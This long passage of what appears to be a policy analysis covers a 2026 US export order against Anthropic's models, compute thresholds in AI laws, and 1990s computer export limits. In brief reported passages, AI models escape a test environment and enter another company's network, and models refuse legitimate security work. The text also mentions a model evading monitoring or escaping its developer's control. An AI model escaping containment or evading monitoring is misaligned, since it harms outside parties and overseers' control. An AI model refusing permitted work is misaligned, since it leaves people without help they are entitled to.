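Reddie's discussion of deemed exports suggests the best argument for the department. If explaining controlled technical knowledge to a foreigner in California counts as an export, then a model's explanation of the same thing might count as one too. But that argument supports controlling certain answers, and Lutnick's order covered the whole model, including ordinary uses such as help with spreadsheets.

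No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, and it had been building Fable 5 into its products. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "existential" in its complaint. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export control statute and two other laws, and asked the judge to strike it down. Anthropic was not a party and negotiated with the department instead. Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case days after news of the order's withdrawal. The department never had to defend its reading of the law, and no ruling prevents it from using that reading again.

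### How the trusted partners were chosen

In his second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted the organisations named in an annex from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios.

Neither the department nor Anthropic announced the names. The list had more than 100 American companies and institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A source told Reuters that the list included many Fortune 500 companies and many existing members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic described the group as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government gave no criteria and no way to apply. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression,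 a free speech group, complained that outsiders could not tell why officials had chosen some companies and not others, according to Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*.

The little public information available suggests some of the criteria. Anthropic had already given many of the listed organisations access in the spring, so the list partly reflected the company's own choices. Links to China probably counted against a partner. Semafor reports that US officials had expressed concern about Mythos reaching partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Every organisation on the list also seems to have been American. Once the government had approved an employer, it treated the nationality of the staff as unimportant. A French engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5, while the European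 Union's cybersecurity agency, which had negotiated access with Anthropic in early June, could not.

It is not public whether any company lobbied to be on the list. Being listed was an advantage because it let companies search their software for flaws with a tool their competitors lacked.

On the same day, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the administration's request, without an order. OpenAI publicly called this a short-term step and said such vetting should not become the norm, Ruwitch reports in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. A customer left out of the preview had even less recourse than Legion, because there was no order to challenge in court.

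### What allied governments asked for

Downing Street spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption to restore British access, and reportedly heard that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating both models when it lost access. American officials indicated that any relaxation of the order was more likely to apply worldwide, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

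Advocates of uniform rules would hope for such a refusal, because exempting Britain would have given Canada, France and Japan grounds to ask for their own exemptions. But the first relaxation, less than two weeks later, applied only to American organisations, which was worse for allies than either a British exemption or a worldwide one.

Other governments wanted a general scheme for access. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron led talks on giving allies access to the most advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that he called the American limits a "bad thing" and that a European Commission spokesman said the solution should not discriminate against partners. Canada's prime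 minister, Mark Carney, concluded instead that countries relying on a few American suppliers should diversify. None of these governments had leverage like China's over rare-earth magnets, and there is no sign that their complaints ended the order.

### The price of relief

Anthropic obtained relief mainly by offering concessions. In the letter withdrawing the controls on 30 June, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's three commitments: to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that he set no criteria for reimposing it and provided no hearing or appeal.

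Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. It promised the government early access to its most advanced models and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Some of this continued work the company was already doing, so it is hard to say how much of it resulted from the order.

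Stricter safeguards also have drawbacks. In a letter dated 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026), five senators described a July break-in in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and entered another company's network. They wrote that the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests.

Access to Mythos also remained restricted after the controls ended. On the day they ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. When it released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only approved partners could use it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test the model before release, the first time this had happened. The Financial Times attributed that decision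 to Anthropic, which had voluntarily restricted Mythos since April.

### Uniform towards users, aimed at one supplier

Until 26 June the order treated all foreign users alike, and in practice it treated all users alike. But only one company had to obey it, which changes what we can learn about lobbying from the case.

Anthropic had all of the affected trade, so the free-rider effect did not weaken its incentive to lobby. Like a firm with a 100 per cent share in the earlier worked example, it had as much reason to seek general relief as a private exemption. Its technical staff met officials almost every day in the first days of the order. Its co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Rival developers could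 gain customers while the models were unavailable, but they also had reason to fear the precedent.

The hundreds of millions of users could free-ride on others' efforts, and most did, but Legion was an exception. If it had won, it would have restored access for every other customer at its own expense, which made sense only because it thought its survival was at stake.

If Lutnick had required a licence for every model that could do what Amazon reported, the rule would have covered GPT-5.5 and several older models, according to Anthropic's evidence. The whole industry would have objected, and he might never have issued it. He could act within days partly because the order burdened only one company. Being able to target one company is useful in a real emergency, but it also makes it easier to act on weak evidence.

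The order's motive is also hard to judge because it covered only one company. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later ruled that this designation was retaliation for public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The ruling did not concern the June order, for which Amazon's report offers a more ordinary explanation, and a government that wanted to punish Anthropic would probably not have settled in 18 days. But Lutnick never explained why the order covered only Anthropic. The House members asked him whether other developers' models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard. In August, the senators were still asking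 for consistent treatment of developers with comparable models and for a way to appeal.

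## Computing thresholds in laws on AI developers

The senators who wrote in August wanted the government to hold comparable developers to the same rules. Legislatures in Europe and the United States have tried to do that with compute thresholds. Every developer above the threshold has the same duties, and those below it are exempt without having to ask, so most of the lobbying is about where to set the threshold.

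Most of these laws also have a test based on company size. In the table, "and" means that a developer must meet both tests, and "or" means that either is enough.

| Law or proposal | Training computation | Spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Over 10^25 operations | None | None |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 | And over $100m to train the model | None |
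| California SB 53 (in force) | Over 10^26 | None | And over $500m a year, for the fuller duties |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Over 10^26 | And over $100m on computing | None |
| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Over 10^26 | None | And over $500m a year, for the fuller duties |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Over 10^26 | None | And over $500m a year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill, July 2026) | Over 10^26 | And at least $1bn in 36 months | And over $50m in 36 months |
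| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10^26 | And at least $10bn in 36 months | And over $5bn in 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Over 10^25 | And over $1bn a year on AI research | Or over $500m a year from AI |

### The European Union's presumption

The AI Act puts general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, in two tiers. All providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

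A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can also argue then that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that tier, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. This lets it regulate a dangerous model that needed little computation, which none of the American laws in the table allows. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Each decision covers one model, so a favorable decision for one company doesn't extend to its rivals.

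The Act's other exclusions depend on use or licence. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission's 2021 proposal had excluded only military systems, and member governments widened this during the negotiations. The Act also excludes models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Providers of open models, whose weights anyone can download under a free licence, do not have to write most of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

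European developers helped to shape the two tiers. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models of every size. The French start-up Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha argued that this would put them at a disadvantage to American competitors. Mistral's adviser Cédric O had been France's digital minister until 2022. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper asking for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models. The December compromise kept binding rules but reserved the heavier ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission thought at the time that only OpenAI's GPT-4, and probably Google's Gemini, had exceeded this threshold. Mistral and Aleph Alpha didn't get the self-regulation they wanted, but their models were initially below the threshold.

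In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive and dozens of other European business leaders asked the European Commission to postpone parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August. In November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not the duties on models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine model providers, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

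### SB 1047 and a clause that would have followed capability

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with fewer operations if they could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size.

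Start-ups and open-source developers objected that this second test would eventually cover small companies as models improved, and that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't control what others do with it. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill in June. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, and Meta, which publishes open models, also campaigned against it. Wiener removed the performance test, added a floor of $100 million in training costs, and dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut down copies outside their control. In August he added a $10 million floor for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, so that somebody who modified a covered model cheaply would not take on its developer's duties.

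Hardly any start-up could have afforded to develop a covered model after these changes, but many still opposed the bill because they were worried as customers. If the bill had led Meta to stop publishing its models, companies that built products on them would have lost their supply, and an exemption for small developers would not have prevented that. Some also expected the threshold to fall later. Under the final text, a state agency could have changed the computation figure starting in 2027, but not the $100 million floor.

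Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recounts that he questioned whether the law should regulate models based on their cost and computation rather than their actual risks. His objection had merit, but the clause that best addressed it had already been removed from the bill.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, mainly requires companies to publish information. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

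The revenue threshold was a late addition to the bill. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published in July 2025, Anthropic suggested a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending, and asked start-ups for their views. Wiener's September amendments set it at $500 million in revenue, with no spending alternative. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions since the latest amendments.

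In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to testing by a federal agency. The enacted law has a much narrower exemption, which lets California accept compliance with a designated federal rule in place of its own incident reports but keeps the publication duties. OpenAI's request may have influenced this provision, though other companies had also been asking for one set of rules.

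New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and forbade them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. In December she proposed replacing most of the text with California's, and signed the bill after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments of March 2026 dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold. A developer with high computing spending but low revenue therefore has lighter duties than under the June text.

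### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, after what LawAI (2026) calls months of intense negotiation. The draft put the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft also had a revenue test for its basic category of "frontier developers". In July, the sponsors introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which dropped the revenue test for the basic category and added two higher tiers.

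The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office sets out what each tier would have to do. All developers above 10^26 operations would publish reports on new models and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. Very large developers would, in addition, have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to continuously assess whether their precautions are adequate.

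Lobbying disclosures would not show who asked for the new tiers. The *Washington Examiner* reported in September that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the bill, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026), an opinion piece by Amuse on X. The piece argues that a shortage of licensed assessors could hold up newer companies, but acknowledges that a "garage lab" would not need an assessor.

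The bill has a gap because a developer leaves the basic tier only if it meets both financial tests. A laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors, spends all of it on training and sells nothing would stay in that tier. Under Anthropic's June framework (Anthropic, 2026), meeting either test is enough, so the same laboratory would have full duties if it spent more than $1 billion in a year.

The FRONTIER Act also lets the official in charge raise the thresholds but never lower them. The official must review them every two years and take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower a computation threshold, because a dangerous model then needs less computation, but the official could not lower it. Some supporters of open models still objected to the bill because a regulator could move the thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in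 *AI #179 Part 2*, saw this as a repeat of the argument over SB 1047. Their fear is unfounded for the computation threshold, at least, because any change to it would exempt more models.

Anthropic's bill became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico reported that the company had been showing it to congressional offices. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's scope by reference to the June framework. The argument since then has been about a different threshold, the amount of harm that would justify stopping a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could act only if it foresaw an imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's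 control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge.

The June framework had offered lawmakers more options, including letting an agency act where a model posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". It also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a regime at least as strong as the framework's own strongest proposals. Critics quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, including the RAISE Act's sponsor Alex Bores, said the bill failed that test. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought a company might sensibly want to limit emergency powers if it did not trust the president to use them fairly; after June, Anthropic had grounds for that distrust.

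Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the harm figures came straight from California law. The draft bill had thus started from figures that California legislators had already negotiated. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino promised to narrow the provisions on state laws and said it was probably time to re-evaluate the harm thresholds.

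### Campaign money

Companies have also spent on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that began in August 2025, raised $125 million that year and chose Bores as its first target. The group wants one national standard in place of state laws. A few very large donors were enough to fund it, although the free-rider effect ought to have made that hard, since a national standard would help every developer. Oliver and Marwell described this way around the free-rider problem.

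Meta separately put $65 million into politics but later took back $25 million, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). All this money pays for general positions on regulation, so none of it can be matched to a particular threshold.

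### Models that fell below the line

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these were among the most capable models anywhere. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes training done after the first long run, so the laws' counting rules do not explain why it is so low. Vladimir Nesov, commenting there, guessed that Mythos and Fable still exceed 10^26 operations and that several versions of Claude Opus do not.

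Better algorithms create an exemption that nobody lobbied for, because they reduce the computation needed for a given capability while a fixed threshold stays the same. If that computation fell by two thirds every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, just above the EU's threshold and far below California's.

A cost threshold can stop covering a model when computing prices fall. An H100 running at a third of its peak speed needs about 84 million hours to do 10^26 operations. That costs $168 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, but $97 million at $1.15. SB 1047 would not have covered the model at the lower price, because its threshold was $100 million.

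A company that earns billions of dollars a year and has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations may also have a model that needed 5 × 10^25.

| Law | What the model escapes | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The release report, the safety framework, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Whistleblower protection for the company's staff |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The release report, the safety framework and 72-hour incident reports | Duties for the company's larger models |
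| FRONTIER Act | All of the above, plus the audit, licensed assessment and emergency orders | Duties for the company's larger models |
| EU AI Act | Nothing | All systemic-risk duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| Anthropic's framework | Nothing | All duties |

If the company had trained no model with more than 10^26 operations, it would not be a frontier developer under California law, and the whistleblower provisions would not apply to it either. Models well below that threshold may also fall under the EU's threshold of 10^25, and Kaplan's post leaves open whether some of Anthropic's do. The European Commission could still designate such models as posing systemic risk.

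The FRONTIER Act would make the gap harder to fill. It would stop states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, a clause its sponsors aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Act might also prevent a state from lowering its computing threshold to 10^25. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identified the same risk to state laws in the June draft.

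Developers of models below the line would also lose protections. For models above it, the Act's emergency order would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get an expedited hearing, and a provisional order would expire after 45 days. The Commerce Department could presumably still send the developer of a model below the line a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, with no hearing and no expiry date.

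Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his remarks in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Mowshowitz blames the harm threshold, since the incident caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. Either threshold could be enough to exempt an incident, so lowering only the computing threshold might not have changed much.

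McCandlish also said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and that the 10^25 line it has recommended since June would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it trains more efficiently. A company deserves some credit for requesting a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, although the same statement also promotes its efficiency to investors and customers. Outsiders had generally overestimated the computation used to train Claude, so until Anthropic published its figures, legislators and journalists could easily have believed that the law covered models it did not.

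### Whether to keep computing thresholds

The argument for thresholds is mostly about the cost of compliance. Without them, Transformer argued in 2024, regulators would have to ask every developer to test for dangerous abilities, which would hurt start-ups and entrench the largest companies. Developers also know roughly how much computation they will use before training begins, so they can tell early whether the law will impose duties on them. Thresholds leave officials little to interpret, so well-connected companies gain little from lobbying them. Transformer proposed setting the threshold just above existing models and raising it if the next generation proved harmless.

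That proposal assumed that the most capable models would continue to be the ones that used the most computation. This was a fair claim for Transformer to make in 2024, but Kaplan's figures show that computation is now a poor guide to capability. In SB 53, the threshold mostly determines which companies must publish reports, so if it misses a capable model, some reports will be missing. The consequences for regulators could have been worse if the threshold had also determined which models a company may release.

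One fix is to lower the compute threshold and exempt small firms by company size, as Anthropic's framework does. Efficient models from rich companies would be covered again, and start-ups would remain exempt. But a fixed threshold of 10^25 would become outdated in the same way, and Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may be needed later. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested in 2025 that the law should regulate large developers as companies instead of singling out models. A spending test of that kind would be harder to fall below by accident, because leading laboratories spend far more on research than on any single training run. But it would miss a small company that copied a dangerous capability at low cost, the case that worried Newsom.

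A threshold could also use a measure closer to capability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare models by how well they predict the next piece of text after their first stage of training. Kaplan replied that later training can add a great deal of ability without improving that score. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, 137 against 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). A limit on prediction scores would have restricted the weaker model first.

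Kaplan would combine capability tests with checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a delay before companies use a new model internally to build its successor. Developers would be much less likely to fall outside these rules by accident. But the rules would replace a number that anyone can look up with judgements about individual models, and each developer would have a reason to dispute the judgements about its own models.

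## US limits on computer exports in the 1990s

In the 1990s, long before it had a computing threshold for AI models, the United States limited exports of powerful computers by a single number for speed, much as BIS now limits AI chips. Technology kept overtaking that limit, and Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush raised it seven times between 1994 and 2002, from 195 to 190,000.

### The measure and the country groups

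BIS, whose name until 2002 was the Bureau of Export Administration, rated computers by their composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The method appears in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). For each computing element, such as an adder or a multiplier, the manufacturer took the rate *R*, in millions of operations per second, and adjusted it for the length *WL* of the numbers in bits:

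$$\text{TP} = R \times \left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{WL}{96}\right)$$

Operations on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and operations on 32-bit numbers counted at two thirds. Where several computing elements shared memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others counted at 75 per cent.

Intel's Pentium III Xeon, a 1999 server chip, ran at 550 million cycles a second and could start two 32-bit additions and two 32-bit multiplications in each cycle. Its adder and multiplier each had a rating of 2 × 550 × 2/3, or 733.3 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which gave the chip a rating of 733.3 + 0.75 × 733.3, or 1,283 MTOPS. A server with eight of these chips had sixteen elements (eight adders and eight multipliers) and a rating of 8,983 MTOPS. Both totals match the manufacturers' figures in *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit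 agency of Congress.

The bureau did not add up the ratings of separate computers on an ordinary local network, so a room full of linked PCs had the rating of one PC. This gap later undermined the whole system of export limits.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, similar to the country groups later used in the AI Diffusion Rule. The limits below come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), and the country counts come from GAO's *Export Controls* (1998).

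| Tier | Countries | Fastest computer allowed without a licence, in MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan, Canada and most of Western Europe | No limit |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland, South Africa and most of Latin America | 10,000 |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Virtual embargo |

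Companies selling computers to Tier 3 countries had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. In China, this could require information that only the US government had.

### Ordinary computers overtake the limit

As computers get faster, a fixed speed limit covers more of them every year. In fiscal year 1994 the government licensed the export of 123 computers rated above 1,500 MTOPS. In fiscal 1997 companies exported 3,330 rated at 2,000 or more, GAO found. Most of these needed no individual licence because the 1996 rule had exempted them. The government approved 395 licences in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997.

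The relief could only be temporary, because ordinary computers kept getting faster. In 1998 a PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated 408 MTOPS, more than twice the speed that had defined a supercomputer until 1994. By October 1999 a single AMD Athlon or Motorola G4 chip exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Controls that had mattered mainly to supercomputer makers were starting to affect companies that sold desktop PCs, and these companies could argue with good reason that nobody had meant to restrict such machines.

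The next table gives the Tier 3 limit after each increase. The 1994 figure is instead the definition of a supercomputer, which came before the tiers. The last column shows an ordinary machine at or near that speed and when it went on sale or manufacturers expected it to.

| Date | New limit, in MTOPS | Stated reason | Ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 (from 195) | Agreement with Japan | Pentium III PC, October 1999 (1,710) |
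| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian; 2,000 military | Machines up to 7,000 would be widely available within two years | Eight-chip Xeon server, 1999 (8,983); Athlon PC, 1999 (2,130) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military from January 2000 | Wide availability made machines up to 6,500 uncontrollable | Xeon servers with eight and four faster chips, July 2000 (12,251 and 6,250) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Expected speed of mass-market chips | Four-chip server, autumn 2000 (about 24,000) |
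| August 2000 | 28,000, civilian and military | Wide availability of machines up to 28,000 | Eight-chip server, early 2001 (26,000) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Rapid technological advances | No single machine; linked PCs had reached about 70,000 by 1999 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32-chip Itanium servers would be widely available in early 2002 | One Unisys server, by May 2002 |

From 1999, officials set the limit to fit particular products. They told GAO that they had based the 12,300 limit on an eight-chip Intel server due in mid-2000, which rated 12,251. BIS later seems to have done the same for AMD's MI325X. But many companies built servers around Intel's chips, so each increase in the computer limit helped a large part of the industry, not just one firm.

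### Foreign availability and "controllability"

The Clinton administration relied more on the argument that American computers had become too common to track than on exporters' usual argument that a foreign rival will make any sale they lose. It took this from a 1995 Stanford University study, *Building on the Basics*, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. The study judged a computer's "controllability" by its power, size, price, ease of upgrading, numbers sold and sales channels. It argued that after a model had been on the market for about two years, owners replaced it and its maker lost track of the old machines. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997.

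GAO found no empirical evidence behind these conclusions. The Stanford study assumed that computers would leak to countries of concern, without estimating what it would cost to prevent this. It put the number of sales at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study was also supposed to assess how countries such as China would use the computers for military purposes, but it did not because the government did not collect the data. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had set the military limit at 2,000 when the study put the uncontrollable level at more than twice that.

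The evidence for foreign availability was weaker still. Three Japanese companies competed with American ones worldwide, but two reported no sales to Tier 3, and Japan and Germany had their own export controls. American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in Tier 3, according to GAO's testimony *Export Controls*. Commerce replied that foreign availability was an outdated "Cold War concept". GAO pointed out that Commerce had told Congress a few months earlier that effective controls depended on setting limits above foreign availability.

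Commerce's argument was reasonable, because a buyer can get an American computer through a reseller even if no foreign company makes one. But it was hard to decide when computers had become easy to get this way. In 1999 the Defense Department told GAO that manufacturers would sell millions of four-chip and eight-chip systems. But an industry study that the department had used forecast sales of about 550,000 four-chip systems and fewer than 200,000 eight-chip systems for 2000. Three of the largest sellers of eight-chip servers also said that customers had to return to them for modifications before adding more chips.

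### Russian laboratories and the notice requirement

After the 1996 rule, companies shipped powerful computers to Russia and China without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Another GAO report, *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, attributes Congress's response to the shipments to the Russian laboratories and to a military buyer in China.

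That response was part of the defence bill for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters now had to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy Departments had ten days to review the sale, and if any objected, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Commerce also had to inspect each computer after delivery. The president could raise the notice level only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days. The report had to cover foreign availability, all military uses of computers between the old and new levels, and the effect of those uses on national security.

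The law delayed increases but does not seem to have stopped any. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the civilian limit at once in August 1999, but the military limit and the notice level only from 23 January 2000. The bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) again raised the licence limit at once, in October 2000, but the notice level only from 26 February 2001. Between those last two dates, a company could sell China a 20,000-MTOPS server without a licence, provided it gave notice and no department objected.

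The scandal and the new law came during the longest gap between increases, from January 1996 to July 1999, and may have made officials more cautious. But four more increases followed in the next 30 months. By then the administration had promised to review the limits every six months, about as long as the waiting period.

The notice requirement produced a lot of paperwork about harmless sales. From November 1997 to August 1999 the government approved exports of 4,092 computers and upgrades above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3, including 1,924 for China. GAO estimated that only 141, or 3.4 per cent, might have been going to sensitive buyers or uses. The inspections also had limited value, because an inspector could confirm a computer's location but not what it was calculating. By 2002 more than 700 inspections in China were overdue.

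### What GAO found about the president's reports

GAO reviewed these reports to Congress and repeatedly found them inadequate. The president's 1999 report did not assess how the newly exempt computers would affect national security, and neither officials nor the regulations defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 military uses identified in a study for the government. In March 2001 GAO testified that the increase to 85,000 was also "not adequately justified" (*Export Controls*, 2001).

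The missing analysis mattered because faster computers had military value. In 1998 the Energy Department concluded that they could help China's nuclear weapons programme more than any other country's, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests and China had to rely on simulation. In 2001, when the export limit was 85,000 MTOPS, the department's nuclear security agency judged that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers.

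Defence officials replied that almost every military task uses computers, so no limit could separate military from civilian machines. They added that the armed forces depended on a healthy American computer industry, which needed export sales to stay ahead. This second argument supported exports in general better than exports to Tier 3 countries, which bought only 6 per cent of the industry's high-performance computers between January 1996 and September 1997. GAO found no evidence in the president's report that licensing significantly burdened manufacturers.

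### The computer industry's coalition

By 2001 the companies were lobbying through the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer makers and information technology associations. Its co-chairs were the president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and the director of government affairs at the computer maker Unisys. In August 2001 the coalition wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. Industry representatives told defence officials that 32-chip servers using Intel's Itanium processor would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the important long-term market, and that foreign competitors would capture the Chinese market if the limit stayed at 85,000.

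President Bush announced a limit of 190,000 in January 2002, and it took effect in March (Bureau of Export Administration (2002)). His report to Congress named ten companies that would make such servers. GAO checked with all ten, and its *Export Controls* (2002) reported that by May only Unisys was producing them.

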